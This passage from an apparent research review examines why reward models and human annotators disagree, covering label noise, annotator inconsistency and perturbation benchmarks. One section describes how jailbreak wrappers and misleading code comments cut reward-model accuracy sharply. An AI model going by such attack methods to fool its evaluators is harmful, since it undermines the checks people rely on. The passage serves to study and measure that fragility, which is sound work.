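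Experiments with LLM judges fit this pattern. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 mathematics and coding prompts, then repeated the run unchanged. The outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed 43.4% of the time where a separate run had produced a tie, and about 5% of the time where that run had produced one of the two highest margins. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two smaller judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and found that many questions on which a judge graded the two answers nearly equally also had high flip rates when the judge had to pick a winner. Yorke's prompts had little to do with values, so a small gap makes a verdict unstable whether or not people disagree about the answer.

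Models also appear to differ in how much noise they add. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models on diverse preferences, compares a trained reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series with a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank a list of answers. Their pairwise accuracies are almost identical, at 69.97% and 69.77%, but the reward model scores 57.95% on consistency across paraphrases and Qwen3-235B scores 16.34%. Both systems faced the same test labels, so annotator disagreement alone cannot explain the gap in consistency.

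### Where majority labels break the link

The flip argument assumes that the model has learned a small gap on contested items, but training on majority labels can produce a larger one. Suppose the training data contain many similar 60–40 pairs, each labelled by the majority vote of a panel of five. The label will match the population's preferred answer 68.3% of the time, so the ideal gap is 0.77 instead of 0.41, and noise of 0.5 flips 6% of the pairs instead of 21%. With very large panels, the label would nearly always match that answer, and the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. A flexible model can also widen the gap by memorising the single label on a training pair.

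With a gap of 3 on a 60–40 pair, such a model would keep its ranking under almost any mild rewording, so stable rankings are not evidence that people agree. If its rankings did flip often, the small ideal gap would not explain the flips, because the rewording would have to overcome the large gap the model had learned. Researchers therefore need to check the learned gaps before attributing flips to disagreement.

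In the experiments in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, soft labels did produce smaller score gaps than majority labels, and majority labels tended to make the predicted probabilities less accurate. With equal noise, a model that correctly represents a divided population will therefore flip more often than one that exaggerates the majority, so a benchmark that measures quality only by flip rate will give a better score to the overconfident model.

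### Three sources of variance

So far a 60–40 split has meant that 60% of people hold one view and 40% the other. The same split could also arise if people answer inconsistently. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates these possibilities for numerical grades. Each annotator has a settled score for an item, the one they would give with unlimited care, and every label they give adds some random error. The variance of a new label, given the data already collected, is then

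Var(label) = σ̄² + E[τ²] + Var(m).

The first term, σ̄², is the average within-annotator variance, which measures how much one person's answers vary when they are asked the same question again. The second is the expected value of the between-annotator variance τ², the spread of settled scores across people. The third, Var(m), is the epistemic uncertainty about the population's average score, m.

Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks as labels accumulate. In Lail's test with dice of known bias, for example, estimated epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.190 to 0.052 as observed rolls increased, while the estimate of the dice's own randomness barely changed.

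If each person labels each item once, the data contain only the sum of the within-annotator and between-annotator parts. For example, in one population of a thousand people, 600 always choose A and 400 always choose B. In another population of the same size, each person chooses A with a probability of 60% every time. Both produce about 600 votes for A, and no statistical method can distinguish the two populations using those votes.

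Asking everyone a second time distinguishes the two populations, because everyone repeats their answer in the population with settled views, but only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) do in the other. If a share R of people repeat their answer, and each person's two answers are independent given their settled leaning, the within-annotator variance is (1 − R) / 2. The total variance of a yes-or-no label is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 here, and the remainder is the between-annotator variance. If 80% of people repeat their answer, the within-annotator variance is 0.10 and the between-annotator variance is 0.14.

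Lail does not separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within a person, because both limit how well anyone can predict a new label. The difference matters for reward models because more careful annotation reduces only the inconsistency within a person. Asking people the same question again is an imperfect test of that inconsistency, since they may remember their earlier answer, which makes them look more consistent, or change their minds, which makes them look less consistent.

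A stable difference between annotators can also come from mistakes rather than values. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* distinguishes stable differences in interpretation from stable tendencies to make mistakes. In one of its examples, two annotators consistently disagree about whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, and the one with medical expertise is right. Differences in interpretation and in tendency to make mistakes both count as between-annotator variance, so a researcher who finds that annotators are consistent still has to find out why they differ.

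In a reward model, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring this uncertainty, points out that the Bradley-Terry model treats the annotator's choice as random but not the score. Any uncertainty about the score therefore comes from ignorance. The most common way to estimate it is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their scores vary. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same preference data disagreed about the same answers on RewardBench. Since all ten had the same annotator labels, the variation must have come from training.

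Counting how often two models rank a pair differently is a poor way to measure how much they have failed to learn about people's preferences, for the same reason that flip rates are hard to interpret. If each model's gap contains independent noise of 0.5, two models will rank 33% of 60–40 pairs differently, but almost no pairs with a 95% majority. Comparing the gaps themselves is better. Gaps of −0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 suggest a divided population, even though one ranking is reversed, while gaps of −3, 0.5 and 4 suggest that the models haven't learned people's preferences on that pair. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on the same data can all learn the same shortcut.

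### What Bradley-Terry learns from a divided population

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, a passing mood or the instructions they received. In the paper's main example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of them from high-income families. Most students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but very harmful to the students who need the money.

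Suppose, for example, that 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But only 20% of students will choose the answer that mentions it, so the ideal gap is ln(0.2 / 0.8), or −1.39. A reward model that learns this gap perfectly ranks the answer that mentions the grant lower, even though that answer is more beneficial on average.

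With more than two answers, the reward model's ranking can even differ from the majority's preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a well-known voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. Suppose three annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and two annotators rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the votes against both B and C, so its Borda count is 0.6. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its Borda count is 0.7. The reward model will score B above A by about 0.3, predicting that 58% of people prefer B to A, when in fact 40% do.

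This model would get the pair A and B wrong in a test against the majority label. The mistake comes from fitting one set of scores to people who rank the answers differently, not from any weakness in the underlying language model, so neither a larger model nor more comparisons of the same kind would fix it.

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that scores can be adjusted freely and that every pair of answers is compared equally often. Most preference datasets contain only a few answers per prompt, and when there are just two, the Borda winner and the majority winner are the same. The effect can still appear when a model generalises across prompts, for example by learning one overall value for cautious answers from many comparisons, but the theorem doesn't give its size.

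Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their average benefit if the deviations of individual views from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because views of it vary far more than views of ordinary advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, since a comparison doesn't record how much the person cares. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* describes a related problem with models that predict both a mean and a spread for each answer. Doubling every mean and spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the scale.

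Hidden context can also come from the developers. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines two sets of comparisons. In one, annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other, they chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each set and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

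| Training labels | Ranked the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model fails on jailbreaks partly because it learned from labels with two different meanings, although the failures look like a lack of robustness. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes handling this kind of inconsistency by first choosing a context, such as the criterion to apply, and then judging the answers in that context.

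Adding context can raise the noise ceiling. Suppose 60% of annotators judge by helpfulness and 40% by harmlessness, the two criteria favour opposite answers, and 95% of the annotators using each criterion pick the answer it favours. Then 59% of labels favour the more helpful answer, and a model that isn't given the criterion can't score above 59% against single labels. A model given the criterion can reach 95%. If the annotators differ in their moral views instead, the model would need some information about the annotator.

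### The predictions side by side

The table below treats each explanation as if it were the only cause. Testing better models can only partly separate them. If a larger model flips less often, the smaller one had a weakness, but label disagreement may still have magnified it.

Failed attempts to raise accuracy also need careful interpretation. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech classifiers rather than reward models, tested majority labels, soft labels and a separate output for each annotator. None of these recovered accuracy on posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, and only calibration improved. Disagreement among annotators would produce this result, but so would a weakness shared by all three classifiers. An estimate of the highest accuracy the labels allow would help to distinguish between these explanations.

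| Test | If the model is flawed | If the labels are divided |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the noise ceiling | Well below it, even on pairs with large human majorities | Close to it, but the ceiling is low |
| Flips under rewording | Common even on near-unanimous pairs | Concentrated on evenly divided pairs, and rare if the model is stable or has learned large gaps |
| Agreement between separately trained models | Score gaps vary widely, unless the models share a shortcut | Score gaps are similar, though rankings may differ when the gaps are small |
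| More labels on the same pairs | Little improvement once the labels are reliable | Better estimates of the split and better calibration, but the same ceiling against single labels |
| Labels on new and more varied pairs | Accuracy rises towards the ceiling | Little improvement once the model is near the ceiling |
| A better base model | Accuracy rises and flips become rarer | Accuracy stops at the ceiling, though flips may still become rarer |
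| Added context | Little change, unless the model had misread the task | The ceiling and accuracy both rise if the context identifies what divides the annotators |

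## Studies of annotators: why people disagree with each other and with themselves

Votes on a preference pair don't show why annotators disagreed, so some researchers have examined the answers being compared, and others have asked the same annotators the same question again. Their results suggest that much of the disagreement has little to do with morals or politics, and that part of it comes from individual annotators being inconsistent rather than from differences between people.

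### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues examined the individual labels in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs. Its annotators chose the better answer or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. The version of HelpSteer2 used in the study has about 12,000 pairs, with each annotator's helpfulness scores on a scale from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between an annotator's scores for the two answers as the preference, treating a difference of 1 as slight and 2 or more as significant.

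They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. Agreement was also low, at 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, on a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size.

One dissenter is enough to make a pair diverging. If 90% of people preferred the same answer on every pair, panels of four would still split on 34% of the pairs, and panels of three on 27%. A stricter count, limited to pairs on which annotators significantly preferred opposite answers, covers 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

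Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 pairs from each dataset to check that they could apply the list consistently.

| Cause | Example of what the two answers differ on | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Whether "pretending to be a database server" means introducing oneself or showing a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
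| Length | How much to write about gold and silver necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| Format | How to lay out a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which bean recipe better imitates the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | Whether to list ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
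| Refusal for lack of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to push back on a question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether an answer names a method that solves a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset because a pair can have more than one cause. Length is the most common cause in both. Length, format and unclear tasks together account for a large part of the disagreement, and none of them has much to do with values.

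The causes of disagreement closest to morals and politics are refusals for safety, the choice between complying and refusing, and the choice between two refusals. They apply to between 20% and 41% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, depending on how much they overlap, but to only 4% of HelpSteer2's. Much of this difference probably comes from the prompts, since MultiPref includes some from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Even if you count aesthetic taste as value-laden, at least 70% of the diverging pairs in HelpSteer2 have some other cause.

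A contested pair is therefore weak evidence of a clash of values. This matters just as much when testing reward models on moral prompts, because two annotators with the same view of abortion may disagree about two answers on it when one is three times as long as the other. To test whether moral content lowers agreement, researchers need to compare moral and ordinary prompts whose answers differ equally in length and format. Asking for "two sentences" will also settle many disputes about length, but no such instruction will settle a dispute about whether hitting an animal is wrong.

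Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, and that treating dissent as noise, as is usual, is mistaken. The reward models they trained on these labels barely distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones. Their evidence about the causes of disagreement is indirect, because they inferred the causes from reading the answers and did not ask the annotators. They measured their own agreement about the causes with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives credit for partly matching lists. It was 0.68 for MultiPref, just above Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667, and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, below it. Errors also played a part in almost a quarter of the diverging HelpSteer2 pairs. Because each annotator judged a pair only once, the labels don't show whether a preference for short answers, for example, is lasting or temporary.

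### Agreement on the features, disagreement on the winner

People who choose different answers may see the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly on LLM judges in *JudgeProfile*, but they also had seven people compare 23 pairs of answers. The researchers chose 21 of the pairs because LLM judges disagreed about the winner, and the other two as controls with a clear favourite. For each pair, the raters first picked the better answer, then said which answer had more of each of two or three attributes, such as humour, conciseness or warmth.

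On the 21 disagreement cases, two raters who both made a choice picked the same winner 57.6% of the time. They gave the same answer about an attribute 92.8% of the time. Those figures correspond to alphas of about 0.15 and 0.86 under the approximation for shuffled pairs.

In one case, a user says that someone stole all their lamps in the night and asks how they must have felt. One answer makes a pun on "delighted" and the other offers sympathy. All seven raters found the first funnier and the second more empathetic, but two preferred the pun, four preferred the sympathy and one didn't choose. On a question about choosing a stand mixer, the raters agreed completely on the three attributes but split three to three on which answer was better.

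The controls reverse the pattern, with 100% agreement on the winner and 84.7% on the attributes, so people can choose the same winner even when they judge some attributes differently. Some attributes, such as humor, are also matters of opinion. An academic's list of hobbies reads "Climbing, pottery, knitting, alcohol. Not necessarily in that order." Three raters found it funnier than the alternative, three found it less funny and one had no opinion.

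The 92.8% may also be inflated, because Cao and colleagues picked a few attributes per pair to make the differences easy to inspect, and most people can tell which of two answers is longer or more direct. They acknowledge that the cases don't show how common the pattern is, and that answering the overall question first may have influenced raters' later answers. Most of the topics are everyday, such as pancakes and leftover bananas. One of the few with a political side is a request for university-published books on Inuit mythology. One answer recommends an anthropologist's work, and the other asks why the user doesn't want books by Inuit people. Six of the seven raters found the second answer more insightful, but six preferred the first.

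A much larger comparison of LLM judges gave similar results. Nineteen judges compared about 50,000 pairs on 87 attributes. When two of them chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In a version with 21 judges, agreement was much lower on questions of fact, at 64.2% for factual accuracy and 66.0% for whether the final answer was correct. When two judges disagreed on these questions, one of them was probably wrong, and they were doing more than weighing the same facts differently.

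Cao and colleagues also counted an attribute comparison only if each judge gave the same verdict with the answers in either order. Without this filter, the 19 judges agreed on 76.5% of the attribute comparisons and 76.7% of the winners, so the advantage disappeared. The human raters answered each question only once, so their answers were not filtered this way.

There is separate evidence that the LLM judges have different priorities. Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. Each judge's weights were much the same in two halves of its data, with reliabilities above 0.9, but the average correlation between different judges was only 0.61. They had too few human judgments to do the same for people. Human agreement of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected by chance, so the results could also mean that the raters saw the differences clearly but had no settled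 opinion about which mattered more. Asking the same raters again would help to show whether they had different priorities or no settled ones.

### When the same person answers twice

Ghafouri and colleagues take from survey research the idea that people may answer a question without having an opinion on it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave unrelated answers, which suggested that many had no opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so their answer depends on the wording or the order of the options.

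Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither dataset was designed to retest annotators, so the researchers searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used a small language model to score similarity, with 1 for identical prompts, and set the cut-off at 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the annotator's two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

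Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 15-point threshold because it is about one standard deviation of the changes in an annotator's scores. In a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, about a third of changes are larger than that, so a rate near 35% is partly a product of the threshold. But a stricter threshold of two standard deviations still flags 14.7% of a larger set of PluriHarms pairs, so the inconsistency doesn't disappear.

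The PRISM rate is harder to interpret. In a robustness check at the same 0.9 cut-off, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs counted as inconsistent, almost three times the rate in the main analysis. The rate also stays between 54% and 55% whether the cut-off is 0.6 or the prompts are identical. If the measure captured confusion about similar prompts, you would expect the rate to fall as the prompts became more alike. It probably stays flat because many of the pairs contain different answers, which can deserve different scores even when the question is the same. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main analysis, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses.

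The best evidence is the 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model that wrote it were the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by what they thought had gone wrong.

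| Content of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Mistake in doing the task | Real but unsettled view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual question | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective question | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden question | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Request to produce something | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

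Ghafouri and colleagues classed 57% of the cases as non-attitudes, but this figure depends heavily on how they defined the term. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, so they counted a large change in its score as a non-attitude. For a value-laden question they could imagine a real preference, so they looked for another category. The pattern in the table therefore reflects both these rules and the annotators' behaviour. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting was interpretive and that a non-attitude can look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference.

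Only four of the 44 cases are value-laden, and none of those counts as a non-attitude. Four cases are too few to support the claim that people often lack views on the value questions that matter most for AI alignment. The analysis also includes only inconsistent ratings, so it can't show how often people rate the same exchange consistently. Context may explain some of the inconsistency, because PRISM's annotators scored replies during live conversations. For example, "You're welcome" may score lower after bad advice than after good advice.

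### Rewording a prompt and removing inconsistent annotators

The harm ratings in PluriHarms allow a closer comparison with reward models. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, and in 281 cases the same person had rated both prompts in a pair. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

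Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 24.2% of the ratings for the reactor pair, 22.2% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software, and 5% for a pair about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs. The last pair consists of two different, harmless questions, one about which degrees are common among the executives and the other about where the chief executive studied. Excluding this pair raises the overall rate from 16.7% to about 23%.

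A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and annotators could reasonably disagree with those decisions. On average, they rated one reactor prompt 15 points more harmful than the other, perhaps because it mentions ignoring alarms. Some of the large gaps may therefore reflect a difference in meaning that the researcher considered unimportant. A follow-up survey adds little support because it had only 15 participants. Two of them (13%) were inconsistent.

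Still, these ratings weaken an argument for the model-flaw explanation. Tests of fragility usually assume that rewording a prompt would not change a person's judgment. That assumption is safe for the names of sea animals, but less safe for requests that sound dangerous in one wording and technical in another. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn people's sensitivity to wording and look fragile even though it reproduces its labels accurately. Researchers could check this by showing both wordings to the same people and comparing how much their ratings change with how much the model's scores change.

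Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the final labels. They ranked annotators by an inconsistency ratio and found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. They then simulated panels of five, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

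The ratio divides the variance of an annotator's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of a random selection of the same person's ratings. It doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers, and someone who sees large differences between prompts on the same theme will get a high ratio. Elsewhere in the paper, Ghafouri and colleagues expect annotators to see such differences. They say that a question about self-injury should get a higher harm rating than a similar one from a person who wants to avoid the risks, and they count a difference of more than 15 points as consistent. Removing annotators with high ratios may therefore remove people who make careful distinctions as well as people who answer erratically.

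The simulation's second weakness is that it didn't include panels drawn from a random half of the annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some verdicts near the 50-point line will change whenever the pool changes, and a random half would have shown how many changes to expect without filtering by consistency.

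Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological measures predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't remove it by screening out a particular group. They also report that it persisted among people who passed attention checks, but they leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### A retest after three days and a hidden swap

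*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use stored information about them, tested consistency more directly. Participants compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%).

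When participants had rated one answer much better, they chose it again in 73.9% of 46 comparisons, compared with 58.6% of 29 when they had rated it slightly better. Preferences that people describe as stronger may well be more stable, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The overall rate of 68% is also imprecise. Its 95% interval would run from about 57% to 79% even if the 75 judgments were independent, and they probably weren't, because they came from only ten people. The remaining 32% may include ties as well as reversals, since participants could rate the two answers about the same.

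Suppose that 68% is typical and that there are no ties. A person whose label matches their own settled preference 80% of the time will repeat a choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Two such people with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time, for an alpha of about 0.36, which is close to the agreement in HelpSteer2. Inconsistency within individuals could therefore produce agreement that low without any difference in their preferences. The tasks and scales differ, though, so this doesn't show that HelpSteer2's annotators have the same preferences.

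Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well people remember and defend a choice they have just made. Fifty online participants compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice on a separate page, where they could no longer see the two answers side by side. On four trials per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected as better. Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

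Many participants then justified the answer they had not chosen. One had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Other justifications matched the original choice, as if the participant remembered it without noticing the swap, and some were too vague to match either answer. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, including nine who described it afterwards but had not objected to any swap.

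Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. It is evidence that a fluent explanation doesn't prove a person had a firm reason for choosing an answer, which matters to developers who ask annotators for written justifications as a quality check. It is weaker evidence about the labels, because the swap came after the participant had chosen and didn't affect the original label. (In a separate experiment, Wu swapped training labels directly.) Someone could also forget the wording of an unfamiliar text and still choose it again if they saw both answers.

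The results may also differ for moral questions. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people noticed 13% of swaps between photographs of faces, but between a third and a half of swaps that reversed their own moral or political positions. This suggests that people hold moral views more firmly than preferences between unfamiliar texts, although they still missed at least half of the reversals. An annotator comparing two chatbot answers about abortion may have a strong view about abortion but only a weak preference between the answers.

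### A split among firm views and an absence of views

Annotators can split evenly because they hold firm, opposing views or because they have no view and pick more or less at random. The votes look the same, but the label means something different in each case, so developers should treat the two differently.

If the views are firm, each label accurately records what one person thinks. Developers can keep the individual labels and look for what distinguishes the two groups, such as their moral views or what they think the answer is for. Rewriting the instructions until everyone agrees would be a mistake if the aim is to represent the public. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a UCLA project that classified television programmes by violence and worked hard for high agreement. The coders put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category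 as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do.

If people have no view, there is no minority opinion to protect, and a reward model personalised to each annotator would have nothing stable to learn. Collecting more votes would only confirm that the split is even. Developers can instead record a tie, leave the pair out, or offer a "no preference" option so that people don't have to invent an answer.

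People without a view rarely choose completely at random. They may favour the longer answer, the one they read first or the one with the more confident tone. If such annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time, the ideal score gap in its favour is 0.41, the same as if 60% of the public had a considered preference for longer answers. Soft labels would preserve this error. The reward model would then learn from the labels to rely on length, and a tester would blame the model for this shortcut.

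Many preferences lie between these extremes. If someone prefers answer A in three contexts out of four, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can be a real but weak preference and that training on it can be reasonable. The variation should come from considerations the person would endorse, such as whether the user seems to want advice or sympathy, rather than from the order of the answers.

Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement as noise when the task is to report something observable, such as how often a name appears in a document, and as information when people have to draw on their own beliefs, such as when deciding whether a text is sexist. They add that some disagreement on subjective tasks still comes from mistakes or poor instructions. A split on a value-laden prompt may therefore reflect considered views or these problems, and a developer can't assume either. Ghafouri and colleagues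 suggest repeating a small set of items to find out, but the most widely used preference datasets rarely ask the same person to rate the same answer twice.

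## Perturbation tests and benchmarks: where reward models fail

Rewording tests have exposed large flaws in reward models, including on safety prompts whose labels few people would dispute. Low accuracy on subjective prompts is harder to interpret because the benchmarks rarely measure how much people agree with each other.

### Twenty-eight ways to change the input

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 transformations to preference pairs from RewardBench. The transformations should not change which answer is better. Some add irrelevant text, such as a random web link or the phrase "and true is true". Others imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typos, and translation into Spanish and back. Each of the rest targets one of RewardBench's four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (conversations with subtler differences), Safety (refusing when appropriate) and Reasoning (mathematics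 and code). For example, one adds the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program and "good" to every line of an incorrect one.

The ten public models tested were among the highest-scoring on RewardBench in December 2024. The misleading comments cut the accuracy of one three-billion-parameter model from 96% to 10%. In the mathematics items, a box marks the right answer and a heading marks the wrong one. Swapping these formats cut one Skywork model's accuracy from 95% to 73%. Disagreement among annotators can't explain either drop, because whether a program works or a mathematics answer is right isn't a matter of opinion.

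The safety items also expose model flaws. In one, a user asks for their roofer's passport number, and the two answers are a refusal and a reply that gives a number. Wu and colleagues placed such requests inside jailbreaks. One jailbreak, which asks the chatbot to play an amoral character, cut accuracy from 91% to 8% for a 70-billion-parameter model that compares answers in text, and from 87% to 32% for the reward model InternLM2-20B. An eight-billion-parameter Skywork model fell only from 91% to 90%. All three were tested on the same pairs with the same labels, so disagreement over the labels can't explain the difference.

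Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own on HelpSteer2, and reported its results by category.

| Category | Accuracy on the original pairs | Drop over all transformations | Drop under paraphrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 15.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 16.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 9.2 points | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 20.7 points | 4.9 points |

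Across all transformations, the drop is largest on reasoning, where the labels are least open to dispute. A model can therefore be very fragile even when annotators have little to disagree about. The column doesn't show that reasoning is more fragile than safety in general, though, because the transformations differed between categories. Wu and colleagues designed several of the code changes specifically to mislead.

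Paraphrase alone gives a fairer comparison, and the drop is still largest on safety. Value-laden content could be making rankings unstable, but there are other possible explanations. HelpSteer2 contains no explicit safety examples, so the model had little chance to learn what a good refusal looks like. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. A paraphrase that makes a request sound more dangerous, or a refusal less firm, could also change a person's judgment, as seems to have happened with some annotators in PluriHarms.

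The reasoning figure of 4.9 is also doubtful, because the category contains only mathematics and code, which the paper's list of transformations excludes from paraphrasing. Ordinary chat, where the drop was 5.0 points, is a more reliable comparison for safety.

### Why a drop in accuracy can hide flips

Accuracy drops are a poor measure of fragility when accuracy is low to begin with. Suppose a model ranks a share a of pairs correctly, and rewording reverses a share f of its rankings, whether they were right or wrong. Reversing a correct ranking loses a point and reversing a wrong one gains a point, so the new accuracy is

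a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f,

and the drop is

a − [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f] = f(2a − 1).

If a perturbation flips 20% of a model's rankings at random, a model with 90% accuracy loses 16 points, one with 60% accuracy loses 4, and one with 50% accuracy loses none. Contested items keep accuracy low even for a perfect model, so a benchmark full of them can make a very fragile model look robust.

Dividing the drop in accuracy by (2a − 1) gives a rough estimate of the flip rate. By this estimate, paraphrasing reversed about 17% of the rankings by Wu and colleagues' model on Safety, 16% on Chat Hard, 7% on Reasoning and 6% on Chat. The model therefore appears hardly more fragile on Safety than on Chat Hard, which isn't about harm. Much of the difference between the accuracy drops in these two categories comes from the model's lower starting accuracy on Chat Hard.

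The estimate assumes that right and wrong rankings flip equally often. Wrong rankings may flip more often if their score gaps are smaller, which would make the estimate too low. Accuracy even rose, from 71% to 83%, when Wu and colleagues added strings such as "and true is true" to the input of the reward model QRM-Llama3.1-8B. At least one ranking in nine must have reversed, although the change counts as an improvement on the benchmark. The estimate is too high when a transformation is designed to favour the wrong answer, as the comments in code are.

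A researcher who wants to know how fragile a model is on contested items should therefore count flips directly.

### Fewer flips from the same labels

Wu and colleagues then retrained their model to score paraphrases alike. HelpSteer2 has a numerical score s for each answer y, so they trained the model to predict that score and added a penalty for scoring a paraphrase ỹ differently:

L = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

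They set α, the weight of the penalty, to 10. The human labels stayed the same, and a language model supplied the paraphrases. Each cell in the table below shows the number for standard training first, then the number for training with the penalty. The flip rates are estimates from the formula above.

| Category | Original accuracy | Drop over all transformations | Drop under paraphrase | Estimated flip rate under paraphrase |
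|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 15.3 → 7.9 | 5.0 → 1.4 | 6% → 2% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 16.6 → 8.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 | 16% → 20% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 9.2 → 5.8 | 11.8 → 3.9 | 17% → 7% |
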